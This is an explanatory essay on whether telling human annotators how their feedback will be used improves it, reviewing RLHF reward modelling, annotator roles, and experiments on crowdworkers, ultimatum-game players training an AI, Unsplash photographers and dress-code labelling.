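# Does Annotators' Knowledge of How Their Feedback Will Be Used Improve Its Quality?

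## What annotators are asked to do and what they may know

In artificial intelligence, human feedback means the judgments that people, called annotators, make about a system's outputs so that developers can train or test the system. Annotators might mark online comments as abusive or harmless, or choose the better of two chatbot answers. Much of this is crowdwork, in which a platform splits a job into small tasks and gives them to many workers, who rarely meet the client or see the whole project. For harder material, developers also pay domain experts, who have professional training or lived experience in the subject, such as physicians.

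Annotators often know little about the system their feedback will shape. It seems plausible that they would judge better if they knew more, and telling them may take no more than a paragraph of instructions. But annotators can know several different things about how their feedback will be used, and the quality of that feedback can be measured in several ways. Researchers can change one kind of knowledge and improve one measure of quality without changing the others.

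### From a judgment to a trained model

A label puts an item into a category. A rating is a score for one output on its own. A preference comparison is a judgment of which of two outputs, usually from the same prompt, is better. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers of language models mostly train on comparisons and keep ratings as extra information. Comparisons are attractive partly because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one.

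Developers use the comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model that has only learned to predict text will reproduce the patterns in that text, including harmful ones, and developers use RLHF to correct this. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the procedure into four steps. First, annotators rank several outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If more than one annotator ranked the same outputs, the developer combines their judgments, for example by majority. The developer then uses the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate any output. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model but depend on the same human judgments.

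To turn comparisons into scores, reward models generally rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that an annotator will choose A. With equal scores the probability is 0.5, and with a gap of 3 it is about 0.95. In training, the developer starts with the annotators' choices and looks for scores that make those choices likely. If 73 out of 100 annotators chose A, a gap of about 1 fits.

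The formula uses only the gap between the scores, so 12 and 11 would give the same result as 2 and 1, and a win for A does not mean that A is correct. Lambert makes the same point about the data, where the chosen answer is the best of those offered but all of them may be wrong. The formula also does not account for annotators' reasons. If the 73 chose A because it was friendlier and overlooked a dangerous omission, the gap is still 1 and the language model will move toward answers of that sort.

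Developers often buy their comparisons from specialised vendors. Buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions for each task, which people outside the laboratory normally never see, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of an accompanying course. What an annotator learns about the work can therefore depend on two companies. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert puts the price of one human comparison at 1 to 10 dollars or more, and that of one from an AI model at less than a cent, so human feedback has to be good to be worth buying. AI feedback has become the default for much of the work, although leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert passes on a rule of thumb that human data are noisy but not very biased, and AI data the reverse.

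### Five things an annotator may know

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) put 222 questions to four public chatbots, including "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?" Suppose an annotator has to rate a chatbot's answer to this question. The answer recommends fluids, light clothing and a common fever medicine in a calm and friendly tone, but it omits that a baby under three months old with a temperature over 38°C needs emergency care. Draelos and colleagues give this omission as an example of missing important information.

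The annotator may or may not know the purpose of the work, for instance that the ratings will train a chatbot for the general public. Someone who knows this can picture a parent acting on the answer, and may read more slowly or apply a stricter standard. Knowing the purpose does not supply the missing fact about young babies, but it can change how hard the annotator looks for problems and which problems they look for.

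Context is information about the situation an item comes from. In the study, the chatbot received only the question, so it didn't know the baby's age. If an earlier message had mentioned a six-week-old baby, the same answer would have been dangerous; for a two-year-old, the omission would have mattered far less. Context can also mislead. An annotator who learns the age from a file that the chatbot never received might blame the answer for ignoring it, when the actual fault was not asking. Draelos and colleagues have a separate category for that fault, missing history-taking, and an annotator can only recognise it by knowing how little information the chatbot had.

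A label may also trigger a decision. The label "problematic" could remove the answer from a live service, count toward a safety score that a release depends on, or just be one of thousands of labels in a training set. An annotator who knows that the label will block the answer can weigh the risk of leaving a parent without help by blocking a sound answer against the risk of harming a baby by passing a bad one. Without that knowledge, the annotator has to guess how bad an answer must be to deserve the label.

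How the algorithm reads the label is a more technical matter, and few people outside the field would guess it. Say the annotator compares two answers, both lacking the warning, on an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Lambert describes such a scale in early work on the chatbot Claude, whose developers reduced the eight points to a plain choice between A and B before training the reward model. The reduction discards whatever care the annotator took over the degree of preference. It also leaves no trace of the annotator's view that both answers are unsafe, unless the form has a separate box for it. An annotator who knew this might use the comment field, or ask to skip the pair. (Comparisons of whole sequences of actions, such as a robot's movements, raise further questions about what the algorithm takes a preference to mean.)

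Annotators may also not know the subject, which here means the rule about young babies. An annotator who doesn't know the rule sees a clear and kindly answer and gives it a high score. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) measured this kind of error with a language model that is now old. Four physicians judged 150 of the model's answers to medical questions and rated 44% of them as low in accuracy. Across three experiments, 300 laypeople then read a selection of the model's answers mixed with answers by doctors. On average, they rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers. In one experiment, they also reported understanding the low-accuracy answers better, at 4.56 out of 5 against 4.32 for the doctors' answers.

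The same experiments suggest that extra information can bias ratings. Participants trusted the accurate AI answers more when the researchers attributed them to a doctor, though the text was the same. Physicians rated AI answers higher when they did not know the source. Draelos and colleagues took the usual precaution of hiding from their physicians which chatbot had produced each answer.

An annotator can have one of these kinds of knowledge without another. A paediatrician may spot the omission at once without knowing that the rating trains a chatbot, and an experienced crowdworker may understand reward models well but know nothing about fevers. Some kinds are also easier to supply than others. A developer can explain the purpose, the decision and the algorithm in writing, and can attach the context where privacy allows. But an instruction sheet cannot give annotators a paediatrician's knowledge,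 only the particular rules that its writer thought of.

### How to tell whether feedback is better

Accuracy against a reference is the share of an annotator's labels that match an answer key. For medical answers, physicians usually write the key. The physicians who worked with Draelos and colleagues called an answer acceptable if it was at least as good as what a board-certified physician in the relevant specialty would write. But only one physician assessed each question, so we can't know how often a second would have disagreed. Shekar and colleagues had four physicians judge each answer and counted it as highly accurate only if none said no and at most two said maybe.

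Agreement is how often annotators give the same judgment. Because two people who guess will sometimes agree, researchers correct for chance using kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect agreement. The measure is convenient because it requires no answer key.

A judgment is valid if it measures what the developer needs it to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that validity comes before any question about how to combine judgments. Their example is the word "helpful", which one annotator may understand as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Three attentive and sincere annotators could therefore give the fever answer quite different scores.

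Developers ultimately care whether a chatbot trained on the feedback gives better answers. The labels are used to train a reward model, which then guides the chatbot's training. The reward model's accuracy in predicting annotators' choices in new comparisons is easy to compute, but Lambert calls it "a proxy for a proxy", because a reward model can predict choices well and still steer the chatbot badly.

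Agreement can rise while validity falls. Suppose two annotators judge the safety of ten answers to the fever question, five safe and five unsafe, as best they can. Each wrongly rejects one safe answer and wrongly accepts one unsafe answer, and they make no mistakes in common. Each is right on eight answers, but they agree on only six, and kappa is 0.2. To raise kappa, the developer tells them to accept any answer under 150 words and reject the rest. Five of the answers are that short, and three of those are safe. The annotators now agree every time and kappa is 1, but they are right on only six answers. A knowledgeable third annotator could have settled the four disputed cases before the rule, but even a hundred more annotators following the rule would repeat the same four errors.

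An annotator's consistency over time has the same weakness. Repeated items expose noisy ratings but not an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative". In a public collection of ratings, for example, Ghafouri and colleagues found noise in the form of someone who had scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Removing inconsistent annotators can also change the results. In a second collection, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the more consistent half of annotators gave scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale, and dropping highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a reward model trained on the remaining ratings would be any better.

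### Extending, giving evidence, deciding

What counts as a valid judgment depends on why the developer consults annotators at all. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment to cases that the designers have no time to decide. They may give independent evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may exercise authority as representatives of the public, like a small legislature whose decisions bind the developer. Coyne's recommendations differ accordingly at each stage of collection:

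| Role | Selection | Instructions | Validation | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People likely to decide as the designers would | Ask which answer best fits company policy | The designers' own labels; agreement | One verdict; disagreement is noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with expertise | Ask what is true, given what the annotator knows | Agreement | Usually one verdict |
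| Evidence about community views | A representative sample, or good judges of opinion | Ask what most people would think | Neither agreement nor designers' labels | The share on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Ask what the system should be able to do | Neither agreement nor designers' labels | A fair rule, with majority vote as a starting point |

The differences follow from what counts as a mistake in each role. Designers who use annotators as an extension of themselves may overrule any judgment they disagree with. If the annotators are giving evidence about a fact, designers who overrule them without knowing more are discarding information. The case for a majority verdict on facts goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem. If judges err independently and each is right more often than not, a majority of them is more likely to be right than any one alone.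 When the evidence is about public opinion, a split of 60 to 40 is itself the finding, and pressure to agree would destroy it. When annotators have authority, their decision sets the standard, so there is no independent answer for their agreement to confirm.

The value of informing annotators also depends on their role. When they serve as an extension of the designers, they benefit from knowing the designers' intentions, including the planned use and the difficult cases, because success means conforming to those intentions. When they provide evidence about facts, subject knowledge and context matter most. Telling them what the designers hope to find could do harm by biasing their errors in the same direction, which would violate Condorcet's condition of independence. When they act as an authority, knowing the use is close to a requirement, whether or not it makes any label more accurate,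 because people can hardly decide something without knowing what they are deciding.

Telling annotators how their judgments will be used may change the question they answer. Coyne counts wording about how developers will use the judgments as a cue for the authority role. Annotators in any of the roles could be asked "Is this output offensive?", but asking "Should the system be unable to produce it?" invites them to set policy. A developer who mentions the eventual decision in a factual task, hoping for more careful work, may get opinions about the decision instead.

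Coyne therefore recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions, and cites the correctness of a medication dose as a clear example of evidence about facts. In the fever example, people who know paediatrics would judge the dose and the missing warning. The tone could follow the company's taste, and the public should arguably decide whether a public chatbot should give advice on sick babies at all.

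*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) divided the work along similar lines, with five physicians and ten laypeople rating the same medical chatbot answers to 30 patients' questions. The physicians scored medical accuracy, completeness and potential harm, among other things, while the laypeople scored how understandable, trustworthy and actionable the answers seemed. A single "quality" score would have merged these judgments. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), an exploratory study in urban India, found that participants with more education tended to prefer one of two chatbots and those with less education the other. Several participants saw no value in a consultation that ended without a prescription. Their view is good evidence of what users will accept, but not of what is safe.

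Coyne considers the roles of extension and authority incompatible, because annotators chosen for agreeing with the designers lack the independence that gives representatives their standing. Evidence and authority are easier to combine, as in a jury. Extension and evidence usually conflict, unless the designers themselves want to track the facts or the community's view.

Many instructions don't state the annotator's role. An annotator asked to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" cannot tell whether to apply company policy, personal conviction or the standards of the community. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain the low agreement between annotators that is common in the field. If so, telling some annotators whose standard to apply would help them more than describing the product. Coyne's argument is philosophical, and Coyne ends the paper by calling for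 experiments on how much instructions change what annotators do.

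## Experiments that tell people what their work is for

Experiments that began well before chatbots partly answer Coyne's call for experiments on instructions. Economists and psychologists have told some people what their work was for, left others uninformed, and compared what the two groups produced. The best of these studies choose at random who is told what, so a difference between the groups comes from the information or from chance, rather than from the kind of person who asks questions. Most of the studies vary what people know about the purpose of their work. None of the participants rated a chatbot, however, so applying the results to chatbot feedback requires some interpretation.

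### Marking cells with and without a reason

For *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) hired 2,471 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdwork marketplace, to mark cells in medical images. About half the workers were in the United States and the rest were in India. They thought it was an ordinary job. Each image contained 90 cells, and the instructions were to click the exact centre of every one.

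Everyone had to watch an unpaid three-minute video and pass a quiz before starting. The purpose group's video opened by thanking them and telling them that researchers had more medical images than they could label and needed help from ordinary people. The script referred to cancerous tumour cells. The no-purpose group got the same instructions on technique and pay, but no thanks and no reason for the work, and their script called the cells "objects of interest". The discard group got the no-purpose version and also learned that nobody would record their labels, which they had to acknowledge in the quiz.

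Workers earned 10 cents for the first image, 9 for the next, and so on down to 2 cents, where the rate stayed. Each image took about five minutes. Workers could stop after any image, so the number they completed measures how long they were willing to keep working as the pay fell.

| What workers learned | Labelled at least one image | Labelled five or more | Cells marked within 5 pixels of centre | Cells marked within 2 pixels | Average hourly pay |
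|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The work helps cancer researchers | 80.6% | 45.6% | 93.0% | 67.6% | $1.34 |
| No purpose given | 76.2% | 37.1% | 90.4% | 65.1% | $1.41 |
| The labels will be discarded | 72.3% | 34.3% | 88.3% | 61.4% | $1.49 |

Knowing the purpose clearly increased how much work people did. More people started the task, and the share who labelled five or more images was 8.5 percentage points higher than in the no-purpose group, a relative increase of 23%.

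The effect on accuracy is less clear. The averages in the table weight each worker equally, and by that measure the purpose group was 2.5 points better at marking cells within two pixels. But buyers pay for labeled images, and prolific workers label more of them. When Chandler and Kapelner weighted each image equally and adjusted for country, the advantage shrank to 0.7 points. The margin of error runs from a loss of almost three points to a gain of four, so knowing the purpose may have helped a little or not at all. The 3.9-point gain among American workers is at the edge of what chance could produce, and the 3.1-point loss among Indian workers is well within it.

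Some of the extra images may have been labelled poorly. Accuracy was about 14 points lower after a worker's tenth image, and Chandler and Kapelner suspect that people who labelled very many images were working too fast. If a sense of purpose keeps people working longer, it also adds more of this less accurate work, which lowers the average.

The task also left little room for a sense of purpose to improve quality. Wanting to help cancer patients doesn't help a worker find the centre of a cell, and everyone had the same instructions for doing so. Mechanical Turk penalises bad work, so the no-purpose group also had a reason to be careful. Workers were, however, free to choose how many images to label.

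The discard group, by contrast, labelled about as many images as the no-purpose group but was 7.2 points less accurate image for image, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The true loss may be larger, because more people in this group dropped out early, and Chandler and Kapelner presume that the dropouts would have done worse work than those who stayed.

In a survey taken only by people who finished, the discard group rated the task about as meaningful as the no-purpose group did (3.44 out of 5 against 3.54), while the purpose group rated it 4.37. Demoralisation from pointless work may therefore not explain the discard group's behaviour. Chandler and Kapelner suggest more simply that this group had no incentive to place the labels carefully because nobody was going to check them. If so, the group reacted more to the lack of checking than to the lack of purpose, and an annotator who suspects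 that nobody looks at the ratings might react in the same way.

The pay figures are weak evidence that people accept lower pay for meaningful work. The purpose group earned the least per hour, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The falling pay rate would also tend to produce them by itself, since anyone who stays for a tenth image earns less per hour than someone who leaves after the first.

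The design also does not isolate the effect of purpose. The purpose group received thanks as well, heard "tumor", "cells" and similar words 16 times before labelling anything, and had reminders in eight places on the screen. Some of the uninformed workers guessed, including one who wrote that they had assumed the objects were cells and had found that "kind of interesting". Such guesses would make the measured effect of purpose smaller than the real one.

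Another experiment, published in 2011, combined different levels of pay on Mechanical Turk with framing the task as helping others. This framing did seem to raise the quality of the work. It also worked better together with pay, contrary to an older worry that pay weakens people's wish to help.

Lyons and Zhang (2019), in *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort*, found almost the reverse of Chandler and Kapelner's result among unpaid volunteers on the largest platform for crowd science. Giving volunteers clearer information about either a task's desired outcome or the labour it required reduced the quantity of contributions but raised their quality. Lyons and Zhang think the information improved the match between volunteers and tasks. If so, it worked partly as a filter, and average quality could rise without anyone trying harder. The results may differ from those of the cell-marking study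 because an appeal about overwhelmed cancer researchers draws people in, while a plain description of the job lets them decide it doesn't suit them.

### Teaching an AI to share

In all of these experiments, the purpose of the work was research or charity. A group at Washington University in St. Louis has used a bargaining exercise called the ultimatum game to study what happens when the purpose is to train an AI.

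Two players, a proposer and a responder, have $10 to split. The proposer suggests a division, such as $8 for the proposer and $2 for the responder. If the responder accepts, both receive those amounts; otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people tend to reject offers below about 30% of the total. One prominent explanation is that such offers make them angry enough to give up money to punish the proposer.

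In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) recruited people online to play 24 rounds as responders. Half the offers came from an AI and half from other people. Offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers classed those of $3 or less as unfair. They told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI, which they would meet in a follow-up session. They told the 103 participants in the control group nothing about training.

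The training group rejected more of the unfair offers, but the groups did not differ on offers of $4 or more. The published test statistics imply that acceptance rates for unfair offers differed by about a third of a standard deviation, a visible shift that still leaves a lot of overlap between the groups. Rejecting these offers also cost participants little. Their bonus was 5% of their earnings from one randomly drawn round, so refusing a $3 offer cost at most 15 cents.

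Self-interest could explain this result, since people who expect to bargain with the AI later, with a bigger bonus at stake, have a reason to teach it generosity now. Treiman and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 335 people and added a group who were told that the AI would face only other participants. This group rejected unfair offers as often as those who expected to face the AI themselves, and both groups differed from the controls by roughly two thirds of a standard deviation. So personal gain in a later session can't fully explain the result. The researchers acknowledge that reciprocity might still play a part, if participants trained the AI well for others in the hope that others were doing the same for them.

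In every round, the training groups saw a picture of a webcam and a line of text saying that the offer would be used to train AI. The control group saw neither. The researchers meant the picture as a reminder, but a camera can also make people feel watched, and people who feel watched may be more willing to act on principle. The 2023 comparisons cannot separate the effect of feeling watched from the effect of knowing about the training. Even without the camera, a reminder in every round is a much stronger intervention than one sentence at the top of an instruction sheet.

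Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, extended the work to five experiments and found the shift toward rejecting unfair offers in all of them. They also invited participants back and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. People who had trained an AI earlier still rejected more unfair offers, and the researchers conclude that the behaviour had become habitual. If a developer tells annotators the purpose of one project and then moves them to another where ordinary reactions are wanted, the earlier purpose may still affect their judgments.

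The participants' motives remain uncertain. The researchers did not ask participants about their motives or strategies, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), WashU's news report on the study. Kool suggests the experiment may only have brought out a natural tendency to reject offers that seem unfair, and that participants "could just be taking the easy way out".

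*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three later experiments that reversed the AI's role. Participants still responded to offers, but now their answers would train an AI responder, which would later receive proposals from them or from other participants. Someone who accepts $2 gets $2 now and also teaches the AI to accept $2, so if they face it in the follow-up session, they can offer it $2 and keep $8. Participants rejected unfair offers even though accepting them could earn them money in both sessions. Treiman and colleagues infer that people training an AI rely more on intuition and social norms than on deliberation.

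The result counts against the idea that participants were calculating personal profit, but less clearly against the idea that they were deliberating at all. A participant could think carefully, conclude that an AI should not put up with bad treatment, and pay a few cents to teach it that. The data would look the same if the participant had rejected the offer on impulse, out of irritation. The difference matters to a developer because a considered judgment about how an AI should behave is more valuable than a reflex that leads to the same choice.

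### Who reads the notice

Despite these findings, more recent work makes it doubtful that a notice about AI training would change the data wherever it appeared. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let some players decide whether their choices would train an AI and gave some of them the option to read how. Most agreed to the training, and most did not read the information. Those who agreed without reading played much like people who knew nothing about any training, and only those who read the details rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, a long disclosure had about the same effect as a short one, and people spent about the same time reading each.

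Treiman and colleagues conclude that information changes training data only when users engage with it, but their participants chose whether to read the notice. People who open an optional notice about AI training may already be more conscientious or care more about fairness, and they might have rejected more unfair offers even if the notice had been about something else. An experiment that required a random half of participants to read the notice would show more reliably whether reading it changes their decisions.

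With that reservation, the finding helps explain the other studies. Chandler and Kapelner's workers could not skip the video and had to pass a quiz, and the 2023 bargaining experiments repeated the reminder in every round. Both designs made sure that the information reached participants. A paragraph that annotators can scroll past is a weaker intervention, and if it seems to have no effect, that may be because few people took it in. It may also leave only some annotators informed, so that the two groups' judgments differ systematically but are mixed, unlabeled, in the same dataset. A developer who wants annotators to know how their feedback will be used would do well to test whether they know it.

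### Trying harder and answering differently

Knowing what the work was for affected effort in Chandler and Kapelner's cell-marking task, but in the ultimatum game it affected the judgment itself. Every cell had a true centre, so workers could change only how accurately they marked it and how many images they marked. There is no true answer to whether a $2 offer is acceptable, so participants who knew about the training were not being more careful than the control group when they answered differently.

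The distinction matters because inattention weakens the preference a reward model learns, while a change in annotators' priorities can reverse it. Suppose that 100 annotators compare two answers to the question about a baby's fever. Answer A is friendlier, and answer B is drier but includes the warning about very young babies. If 73 choose A, its lead in score is again about 1. Now suppose that a fifth of the annotators stop paying attention and click at random. The expected share for A falls to about 68%, and its lead falls to about 0.77, but the reward model still scores A higher. Suppose instead that all the annotators are attentive and learn that the ratings will train a chatbot for worried parents. If this persuades enough of them to put the warning before the tone that only 40 choose A, its lead becomes −0.4 and the language model moves toward B.

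The usual checks, such as questions with known answers and repeated items, are better suited to measuring effort. They can catch an annotator who has stopped reading, but they can't show whether a change in the annotator's standards was an improvement.

With chatbot answers, the two effects are likely to be hard to separate, because carelessness is rarely as random as in the example. An annotator in a hurry may consistently prefer the longer or friendlier answer, since length and tone are easier to notice than a missing warning. More effort would then change which answer wins. If raters who were told the purpose gave different ratings, researchers would need further measures to explain why, such as the time spent on each item and the errors on items with a known answer.

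### Bias or better guidance?

Treiman and colleagues treat the shift in the ultimatum game as a problem because algorithms that learn from behaviour are designed on the assumption that people are acting as they ordinarily would, but whether it is a problem depends on what the AI is for.

If a company wants a system that predicts which offers people will accept, it needs to know what they do when they aren't trying to teach an AI. The uninformed group gives better data for this purpose. The informed group's data are biased because they would make the system expect too many rejections. But if the company wants a system that makes fair offers, the informed group's choices are more relevant. An uninformed responder decides roughly whether $2 is worth more to them than the satisfaction of refusing. An informed responder can also consider whether an AI should learn that people put up with $2. That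 question is closer to what the company wants to know, and the person who answers it is not misrepresenting anything. Refusing costs the responder $2 in both cases, but an informed refusal may influence many later offers.

In Coyne's terms, uninformed players give evidence about how people behave, while informed players come close to exercising authority over how the AI will behave. A developer can want either, but collecting one and using it as the other causes trouble.

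The shift is also easy to approve of because it happened to be toward fairness. The ultimatum game has an unusually simple standard, the even split, that most people recognise. Treiman and colleagues point out that many practical questions have no such standard. For example, people disagree over how to weigh a patient's waiting time, age and urgency when allocating donated kidneys. If annotators who know the purpose each push for their own idea of fairness on such questions, their disagreement could widen without changing the average. People also don't always push for something decent. Treiman and colleagues recall Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Users deliberately taught it racist and antisemitic remarks, and it was offline within 16 hours. People who know they are training an AI can deliberately influence it, and some will do so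 by misreporting what they think.

Treiman and colleagues limit their conclusions to situations that resemble the game, and rating chatbot answers differs from it in ways that justify this caution. A principled choice in the game costs a few cents, while raters lose no money by preferring the more responsible answer, so a shift could be larger among raters. But raters have no unfair offer to resent, and if resentment drives the effect, it could be smaller or absent. Paid annotators also work under guidelines and quality checks, which leave less room for personal standards than a free choice between "accept" and "reject".

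Annotators also start out knowing more than the game's control group, who were simply playing and had no reason to think of their choices as feedback. Annotators always know that somebody wants their ratings for something, and they may already have guessed what it is, so telling them about the chatbot may only confirm or correct that guess. The game's players are more like ordinary users, whose clicks, purchases and conversations become training data while they are busy with something else. Learning about the training could change how these users behave, even though they never meant their behaviour as a judgment.

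One part of the finding probably does apply to annotation. Participants did not know how the AI would learn from their choices, so they acted on their own theory of it. Annotators who hear only that their ratings will "train a model" are in the same position, and they may not all imagine the same model. Treiman and colleagues expect that people would adapt to a stated learning goal, and might, for example, become more punitive toward an AI they believed was maximising its own reward.

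### Photographers who uploaded less

In Chandler and Kapelner's experiment, the group told the purpose of the work was the most willing to do it, and most of the players in the 2026 experiments agreed to train an AI. But people can also withhold their work when they learn how it will be used, and there is evidence of this from outside the laboratory.

*Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) studied Unsplash, a website where photographers offer pictures that anyone may use for free. In August 2020, the site released a dataset of 25,000 nature photographs that companies could use to train commercial AI. Photographers were not paid and could opt out only by deleting their pictures or accounts. The researchers compared 8,298 photographers who had at least one picture in the dataset with 3,754 whose pictures met the same criteria but were not included.

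Before the release, photographers in the dataset had uploaded about 2.9 pictures a month. Afterwards they uploaded 1.1 fewer a month than expected from the comparison group's trend, a fall of 38%. By May 2023 only an estimated 4.5% had deleted their accounts, against 3.8% in the comparison group. A smaller set of photographers with known Instagram accounts showed no similar drop in uploads on Instagram, so they do not seem to have lost interest in photography.

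This was a natural experiment, not a randomised one. The selection of pictures was close to arbitrary, but photographers with many eligible pictures were more likely to have one selected, and those in the dataset had already been uploading about three times as much as the others. Peukert and colleagues rely on the fact that the gap between the groups had been stable for 18 months and changed abruptly at the release.

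The study also did not vary or measure what photographers knew. Unsplash announced the release on its blog and in a newsletter that users receive by default, and Peukert and colleagues infer from this that the average user was aware of it. The comparison group, whose pictures were in a second dataset for non-commercial research, received the newsletter too. The difference between the groups was the commercial use of one group's work without consent or pay. A photographer who objected to that might not have objected to a paid job with the same purpose. Annotators are in a different position from the photographers because they lose income if they withdraw.

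Photographers with professional equipment reduced their uploads more than amateurs did, and successful photographers more than less successful ones. Those with several pictures in the dataset cut back almost twice as much as those with only one. The new pictures were about 30% less novel, by a measure based on their keywords, mainly because the mix of people uploading had changed. An AI developer who recruits physicians or other domain experts has some reason to watch for the same pattern, because people with the most valuable skills may have the most to lose from a system that learns those skills, and they can usually find other work.

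## Experiments that change the question or the rules

Developers can also change what annotators know about a decision without describing the project, simply by asking a different question. "Is this skirt short?" and "Does this outfit break the dress code?" may concern the same photograph, but an annotator who hears about the dress code knows that something follows from the answer. Several experiments kept the items the same and varied the question, the standard or the detail of the instructions. None of them varied what annotators knew about the AI system itself, so they test knowledge of the decision and its rules rather than knowledge of purpose. (Developers can also reword a question to suit the algorithm that learns from the answers, which is a different kind of change.)

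### Facts or verdicts

Suppose an employer wants software that checks outfits against a dress code. Annotators could report facts, such as whether a skirt is short, and a program could apply the code. The annotators wouldn't need to know the code, and their opinions of it couldn't distort the result. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this method leads to the same decisions as asking people directly whether an item breaks the code.

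They wrote four short codes, modelled on real ones. Each code prohibits three features, and any one of them is enough for a violation.

| Items | Prohibited features | Extra violations when annotators reported features (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of outfits, for an office or school | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 points |
| Photographs of meals, for a school | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
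| Photographs of dogs, for an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; aggressive in appearance | 15 to 20 points |
| Online comments, for a discussion forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

Each setting had 2,000 items, and 20 Mechanical Turk workers judged each item in each version of the task, for a total of 40,000 judgments per version in each setting. In all, 3,373 people took part. The feature group answered yes or no for each of the three features and never saw the code. If a person said yes to any feature, the researchers recorded a violation. The verdict group read the code, decided whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified the decision. Nobody could do both versions in the same setting. Workers joined whichever version was open when they arrived, so the assignment was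 not strictly random.

Logically, the two methods should give the same result. But in all four settings, the feature group's answers produced more violations.

For example, two groups of 20 people might see a photograph of a woman in a sleeveless blouse with a small printed logo and a skirt that ends just above the knee. (The counts in this example are invented.) In the feature group, five people call the skirt short, four call the skin exposure high, and five report the logo as a graphic. Three people report two features each, so 11 people report at least one. The program counts 11 violations and rejects the outfit by majority. The verdict group sees the same photograph with the dress code beside it, and nine people decide that she has broken the code, so the outfit passes. The groups differ by ten percentage points, which is about average for a photograph in the clothing set.

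Part of the reason is that the program records a violation if any answer is yes, so each doubtful answer makes a violation more likely. If an annotator has a 10% chance of wrongly reporting each of three features, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong report is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Someone who judges the outfit as a whole can notice that it is borderline in three respects and still find it acceptable.

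This can't be the whole explanation, because the feature group was also readier to report single features. For 11 of the 12 features in the four codes, more people said the feature was present when they didn't have a code to apply. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people who have to give a verdict also give the benefit of the doubt. A wrong description does little harm, but a wrong verdict may hurt someone. A person who wants to do as little harm as possible should declare a violation only if

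p > F / (F + M)

where p is the probability that the outfit really breaks the code, F is the cost of a false accusation and M is the cost of missing a violation. If the costs are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If a false accusation is twice as bad, the threshold is about 0.67. An annotator who is 60% sure that the skirt counts as short would then report a short skirt but not a violation.

The researchers offer this as one interpretation and did not measure participants' reasons. It doesn't fit the pattern across settings especially well. The gap was largest for meals and dogs, but if people were lenient mainly to avoid harming the person they judged, it should have been largest for outfits and comments, which belong to a particular person. The features in the meal and dog codes may just have been more ambiguous, since a photograph rarely shows how much sugar is in a meal.

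The two methods differed more often on ambiguous items. They gave significantly different verdicts on only 3.5% of the comments but 37.8% of the meals, and on 63% of the meals that had divided the feature group by at least 20%. People are also most likely to appeal decisions on borderline items like these.

The verdict group also knew the setting, which the feature group did not. Skin exposure that is high for an office may be ordinary for a night out. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore added a group who reported features but were also told why someone wanted to know, for example to evaluate whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". This group's answers still differed from the verdict group's. For meals and dogs, they did not differ detectably from the original feature group's. For comments, the extra information increased the share of items with significantly different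 results from about 4% to 10%.

This comparison is directly relevant to what developers should tell annotators, because it separates knowing about a decision from having to make it. A single line about the setting did not lead people to answer as though they were deciding. That line did not include the code, though, and a fuller description might have had more effect.

### What the models learned

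Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested how well they predicted the verdict group's decisions on new items. Models trained on the feature group's labels were less accurate and flagged more acceptable items as violations. Using these labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data. For the forum comments, replacing a small language model with a larger one improved accuracy by 2.1%, while keeping the small model and switching to verdict labels improved it by 5.5%. Results for the comments varied considerably between training runs, so these two figures are less certain than the general pattern.

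The test treats the verdict group as correct, so its design favors models trained on verdicts. That is reasonable if the goal is to reproduce people's decisions. But an employer who wants the code applied literally could object that the verdict group was lax, because the code prohibits all graphics and the logo is a graphic. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether it is better to establish the facts before reaching a verdict. They point out that juries usually deliver a verdict without first reporting what they found to be true.

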